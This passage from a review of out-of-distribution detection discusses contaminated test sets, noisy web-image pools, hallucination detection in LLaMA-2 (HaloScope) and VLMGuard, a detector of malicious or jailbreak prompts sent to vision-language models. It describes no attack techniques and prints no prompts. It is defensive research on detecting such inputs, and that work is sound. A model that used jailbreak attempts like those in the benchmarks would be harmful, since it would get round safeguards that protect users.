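In most of the experiments described so far, researchers added the outliers themselves and so knew which inputs they were. When outliers get into a pool by accident, someone has to identify them another way, such as by inspecting the images or comparing answers with a reference. Few studies do this for a whole pool, and some data described as coming from "the wild" is a mixture that researchers assembled.

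### Test sets that contain ID images

The clearest measurements of natural contamination concern test sets, not training pools. Researchers who use ImageNet-1k as ID data usually take their test outliers from existing collections and assume that different class names mean different contents. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, tested this assumption by looking at 400 random images from each of 12 test sets. They counted an image as ID if it showed an object from any of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, even in the background, and ignored unclear cases. These are some of their results:

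| OOD test set | Images that are really ID |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

The sampling error for Places is about ±5 percentage points, so the true share is almost certainly above half. Some of the overlap comes from the class definitions. For example, Places has a "hayfield" class and ImageNet has a "hay" class. Other ID objects appear by chance, such as a zebra in a photograph that illustrates the texture "striped".

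A perfect detector would score badly on such a test. If it scored the ID images in Places like other ID images, it would accept 95% of them at the usual threshold. Its FPR95 would be about 57% instead of 0%, and its AUROC about 70% instead of 100%.

The errors also penalise better models more. In one photo of a desert road, a strong network recognised a pole, which is an ImageNet class, and confidently accepted the image. A weaker network missed the pole and rejected the image, which counts as correct on the benchmark. When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the ID images from their Places sample, the strong network's FPR95 fell by 26.3 points with Mahalanobis distance but by only 19.6 with a simpler confidence score, so the faulty test set had understated the difference between the two scores.

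Contamination probably affects some of the results reported earlier. CADet's AUROC on ImageNet-O was 82.3%. If a fifth of those images are in-distribution and score like other in-distribution data, its AUROC on the real outliers is about 90%.

None of this changes the detector, because it does not train on the test images. But if someone used Places for outlier exposure, its ID images would harm training.

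Bitterwolf and colleagues built a replacement, NINCO, which has 5,879 images in 64 classes, and checked every image themselves. To help them remember the 1,000 ID classes, they displayed a network's five best guesses beside each image. This may have made them more likely to miss objects that the network also missed. Researchers have adopted NINCO but still use the older sets. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) calls NINCO a reliable benchmark and ImageNet-O a valuable one.

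### Images collected by search engine

Search engines offer a cheap way to build a labelled training set, but many of the images they return do not match the query. Albert, Arazo and colleagues (2022), in *Embedding contrastive unsupervised features to cluster in- and out-of-distribution noise*, tried to separate OOD images from ID images with the wrong label. Their method has four steps:

1. Train an encoder on the whole pool with a contrastive loss, ignoring the labels.
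2. Link each image to its 50 most similar neighbours, and use these links to compute 20 new features that place closely connected images together.
3. Within each labelled class, look for dense and sparse clusters. Treat the sparsest cluster as OOD, the other as correctly labelled, and isolated images as ID images with the wrong label.
4. Train a classifier that corrects the wrong labels. Use the OOD images only in a contrastive loss, to improve the features.

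In the third step, unusually, the OOD images form a cluster and the mislabelled ID images are the isolated points. Albert and colleagues argue that contrastive training pulls images of one class together, while OOD images, which are too varied to form a compact group, spread over another part of the feature space. A compact group of similar outliers would not fit this explanation, and the method could mistake it for a class.

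To test the idea, they trained a simple linear classifier on image features labelled with their true origin, ID or OOD, and measured how well it separated the two. On CIFAR-100 with planted outliers and some wrong labels, it classified 98.21% of images correctly with outliers from a small-image version of ImageNet and 95.95% with outliers from Places365. They attribute the lower figure to Places365 having less varied images.

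The classifier did even better with images from the web, at 99.66% and 99.54% for two contamination rates. Although these outliers are natural, the data set's makers inserted them into miniImageNet, a subset of ImageNet, at chosen rates, so it is known which images are outliers. The web images may therefore also differ from the others in ways unrelated to their content, as in tests that combine two data sets.

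These results qualify Han and colleagues' concern that contrastive training spreads hidden outliers too evenly for a detector to find them. With many ID classes, the features can still be enough to separate the outliers. But the linear classifier had the true labels, so its accuracy doesn't show how well a method could find the outliers without them.

Albert and colleagues tested their method on a naturally mixed pool from WebVision, a collection of search results for ImageNet's class names. They trained on its first 50 classes, about 65,000 images. Nobody has marked which of these images are OOD, so the method's accuracy at finding outliers there is unknown, and they report only how accurately the final classifier labels ordinary images. On ImageNet test images, a single network trained with their method was 74.20% accurate, compared with 71.44% for a standard network without noise correction.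 Averaging two networks raised this to 76.64%, compared with 75.88% for the best earlier method in the same comparison. The method therefore seems useful for training classifiers on real web data.

The study also provides indirect evidence that outliers affect an encoder. When the researchers started classifier training from an encoder pretrained on the contaminated CIFAR-100 pool, instead of from random weights, their method's accuracy fell from 72.95% to 71.62%, and the accuracy of another method for noisy labels fell from 70.54% to 66.76%. They suspect that the pretrained encoder had already learned features for the outliers, which made it easier for the classifier to memorise their false labels. They did not retune the training settings, which could explain part of the drop.

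### A mixed pool that seemed to help

SSD, the detector that scores images by their Mahalanobis distance from the centre of the pool, seems to be a counterexample to the claim that contamination harms detection. Sehwag and colleagues first trained it on 5,000 images from STL-10. When they added 10,000 of STL-10's 100,000 unlabelled images, AUROC against CIFAR-100 rose from 94.7% to 99.4%. They present this as evidence that SSD benefits from more unlabelled data.

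The added images almost certainly included some outliers. The data set's official page says that the unlabelled images come from a "similar but different distribution". git-disl's *The STL-10 dataset* mentions bears, rabbits, trains and buses, none of which belong to the ten labelled classes. All four are classes in CIFAR-100, so the pool probably contained some of the same kinds of object as the test outliers. π is unknown because nobody has counted the outliers in the pool.

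Such a pool could still help for three reasons. First, it is larger, and 15,000 images allow a much better estimate of the feature covariance than 5,000. SSD's main network produces 2,048 features, so the covariance matrix has about 2.1 million distinct entries. Second, outliers of many types stretch the covariance less than a compact group would. Third, an encoder that has to tell bears from dogs may learn features that help separate the two, like the frozen ImageNet encoder that distinguished cats from dogs well.

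A detector may also have been able to score well on this test by detecting blur instead of recognising new objects. STL-10 images are 96 pixels wide and CIFAR-100 images are 32, so Sehwag and colleagues enlarged the CIFAR-100 images to match, which made them blurry. The bears in the test were therefore blurrier than the bears hidden in the pool. Training on more sharp images, whatever they show, could make the blurry ones easier to detect.

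The result is weak evidence that contamination is harmless, and even weaker evidence that it helps. The experiment compares a large, mixed pool with a smaller one, but not with a clean pool of the same size. A fairer experiment would add 10,000 images of the ten ID classes in one run and 10,000 mixed images in another, then test both detectors on sharp photographs of unfamiliar objects.

### A language model's own mistakes

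Language models produce their own contaminated pools, because some of their answers are false. Du, Xiao and Li (2024), in *HaloScope*, treat a collection of answers as a Huber mixture in which truthful answers are the inliers and hallucinations, or made-up claims, are the outliers. Their method resembles SAL's filter, which shares its first author, but it uses the model's internal features instead of gradients and the average of the pool instead of a clean reference:

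1. Record the model's internal features at the last word of each answer, and subtract the pool's average.
2. Find the few directions along which the features vary most.
3. Score each answer by its squared distance from the average along these directions, giving more weight to directions with more variation.
4. Label answers above a threshold as hallucinations and the rest as truthful, then train a small classifier on these provisional labels.

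The mixture is partly natural because the false answers are the model's real mistakes, but the questions come from benchmarks, so π is not the rate of false answers in ordinary use. The researchers judged truthfulness automatically, counting an answer as truthful if a learned measure of text similarity scored it above 0.5 against a reference answer.

The table gives AUROC in percent for LLaMA-2-7B, a small model from 2023.

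| Questions | HaloScope | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 78.6 | 68.0 |
| TriviaQA | 77.4 | 76.0 |
| CoQA | 76.4 | 74.7 |
| TyDiQA | 94.0 | 80.4 |

On TruthfulQA, a classifier trained on the true labels reached an AUROC of 81.0%, only 2.4 points more. However, the pool contained just 512 answers, and the results vary by more than that gap. With 500 answers, for example, AUROC was 75.5%.

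The rule for labelling answers true or false affects results as much as the choice of method. When Du and colleagues labelled the same answers with ROUGE, which counts overlapping words, instead of their original similarity measure, HaloScope's AUROC on TruthfulQA fell to 74.2%. One competing method rose from 55.7% to 67.8%, and another fell from 56.8% to 42.6%. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) examines this problem more widely by evaluating detectors with labels from ROUGE and from a language model acting as judge.

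HaloScope also needs labels, although it is described as a method for unlabelled data. It uses 100 labelled answers to choose the layer, the number of directions and the threshold. For TruthfulQA, that is about one labelled answer for every five in the pool. A classifier trained on those 100 answers alone would be a useful comparison.

The score itself depends on false answers being rare. Suppose that the centres of the truthful and false answers lie a distance D apart along the main direction. The pool's average is then πD from the truthful centre and (1 − π)D from the false one. The squared distances differ by

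(1 − π)²D² − π²D² = (1 − 2π)D²

This is 0.8D² at π = 0.1 but zero at π = 0.5. When π is above 0.5, truthful answers are further from the average, and the ranking reverses unless false answers also vary much more. A weak model facing hard questions can easily be wrong more than half the time.

*OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark of hallucination detectors, avoids this reversal by using labelled training answers to decide whether a high or a low score should indicate a hallucination. Its version of HaloScope is therefore supervised, and its results provide little evidence about learning from an unlabelled pool.

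*Steer LLM Latents for Hallucination Detection* (2025) introduces TSV, which also gives provisional labels to selected unlabelled answers. The paper reports AUROCs of 80.9% on TruthfulQA and 85.2% on TriviaQA, both higher than HaloScope's. In a test with a newer model, raising the share of wrong provisional labels from 5% to 25% lowered AUROC only from 84.2% to 81.3%. Mistakes by SAL's filter had a similarly small effect on its final detector.

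### Malicious prompts in an assembled pool

*VLMGuard* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applies nearly the same method to prompts sent to vision-language models, which accept both images and text. The outliers are malicious prompts, such as attempts to obtain harmful instructions. The pools contain no traffic from a real service, although the paper describes learning from users' prompts "in the wild". The researchers combined benign and malicious prompts from public benchmarks, used the benchmarks' labels as ground truth and set π to 0.5%. The contamination is therefore planted, although at a more realistic rate than in most image tests.

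The AUROC values, in percent, are for a detector built on features from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model. The last column gives the results of having GPT-5.4, a much larger OpenAI model, rate each prompt.

| Benchmarks combined | Benign prompts in pool | Malicious prompts in pool | VLMGuard | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JailBreakV and GPT4V-Caption | 16,023 | 80 | 98.1 | 94.2 |
| VLGuard and MLLMGuard | 977 | 4 | 94.4 | 86.4 |
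| VLGuard and MSSBench | 1,275 | 6 | 92.0 | 87.6 |

Four or six examples are very few for learning what malicious prompts look like. In the last pool, the filter flagged five malicious and 15 benign prompts, and the final classifier trained on all 20 as if they were malicious. With a single malicious prompt in the pool, AUROC was still 88.2%.

The hidden outliers are very unlikely to be the main source of this success. The pretrained model's features probably already separate many malicious prompts from benign ones. Fang and colleagues also used 100 labelled prompts to choose the layer, the number of directions and the threshold. Even if only 10 of those prompts were malicious, they would outnumber the malicious prompts in the two smaller pools. The labels may also explain part of the lead over GPT-5.4, which was given no examples of what each benchmark labels as malicious. VLGuard, for instance,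 labels some requests for medical or financial advice as malicious.

Adding benign prompts while keeping the number of malicious prompts fixed made detection worse. AUROC fell from 97.8% to 92.0% as the number of benign prompts rose from 100 to 1,275. The theory for the clean-reference setting may explain this. If a pool of m inputs contains k outliers, the outlier fraction is π = k/m, and the error term proportional to 1/(π√m) becomes proportional to √m/k. This term grows when m increases and k stays fixed. A service that collects every prompt could face this problem, because benign traffic may grow much faster than the number of attacks.

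At π = 0.9, AUROC was 95.8%, although the calculation for HaloScope predicts that the score reverses. Malicious prompts may vary more than benign ones, which would keep their scores high even when they are the majority.

Benign and malicious prompts from different benchmarks could also differ in style, and the detector could separate them by style instead of by malicious content. Fang and colleagues checked this by taking both kinds from VLGuard alone. The detector's AUROC was 91.1%, compared with 84.1% for the better of two competing methods, so differences between sources do not explain most of the result.

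On the second pair of benchmarks, VLMGuard caught 74.5% of malicious prompts at a false-alarm rate of 1%. At those rates, among 10,000 prompts with π = 0.5%, it would catch about 37 of the 50 attacks and raise about 100 false alarms. The paper also reports a detection rate of 33.3% at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, but the test had only 558 benign prompts, too few to measure such a low rate.

### What each kind of outlier can reveal

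Natural contamination shows which outliers actually get into a data set, and experimenters would not always choose the same ones. In WebVision, Albert and colleagues' method found groups among the images it marked as OOD that shared a black background, a face, a hand or some text. STL-10's unlabelled images include objects closely related to the ID classes. Planting house numbers among photographs of animals reproduces neither pattern. An experiment with planted outliers would also have missed the hay and zebras in the ImageNet test sets, because its designers would have trusted the class names too.

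Planted outliers are better for measuring cause and effect, because an experimenter can change π while keeping the rest of the pool the same, a comparison the STL-10 result lacks. The experimenter also knows where every input came from and so can count a filter's mistakes, which nobody can do for WebVision.

In a stronger study, researchers would inspect every item in a natural pool, replace the outliers they find with inliers, and train the same detector on both versions. The difference in performance would measure the harm done by naturally occurring outliers, with pool size held constant. None of the studies in this section does this, probably because inspecting a large pool takes a lot of work.

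Estimating π takes much less work. If a reviewer checks 400 randomly chosen items and finds 12 outliers, the estimate is 3%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2 to 5%. Unlike estimates from unlabelled data alone, this requires no assumption about how the outliers are distributed. However, the reviewer must be able to recognise outliers, and a bus among photographs of birds is easier to recognise than early disease on a chest film.
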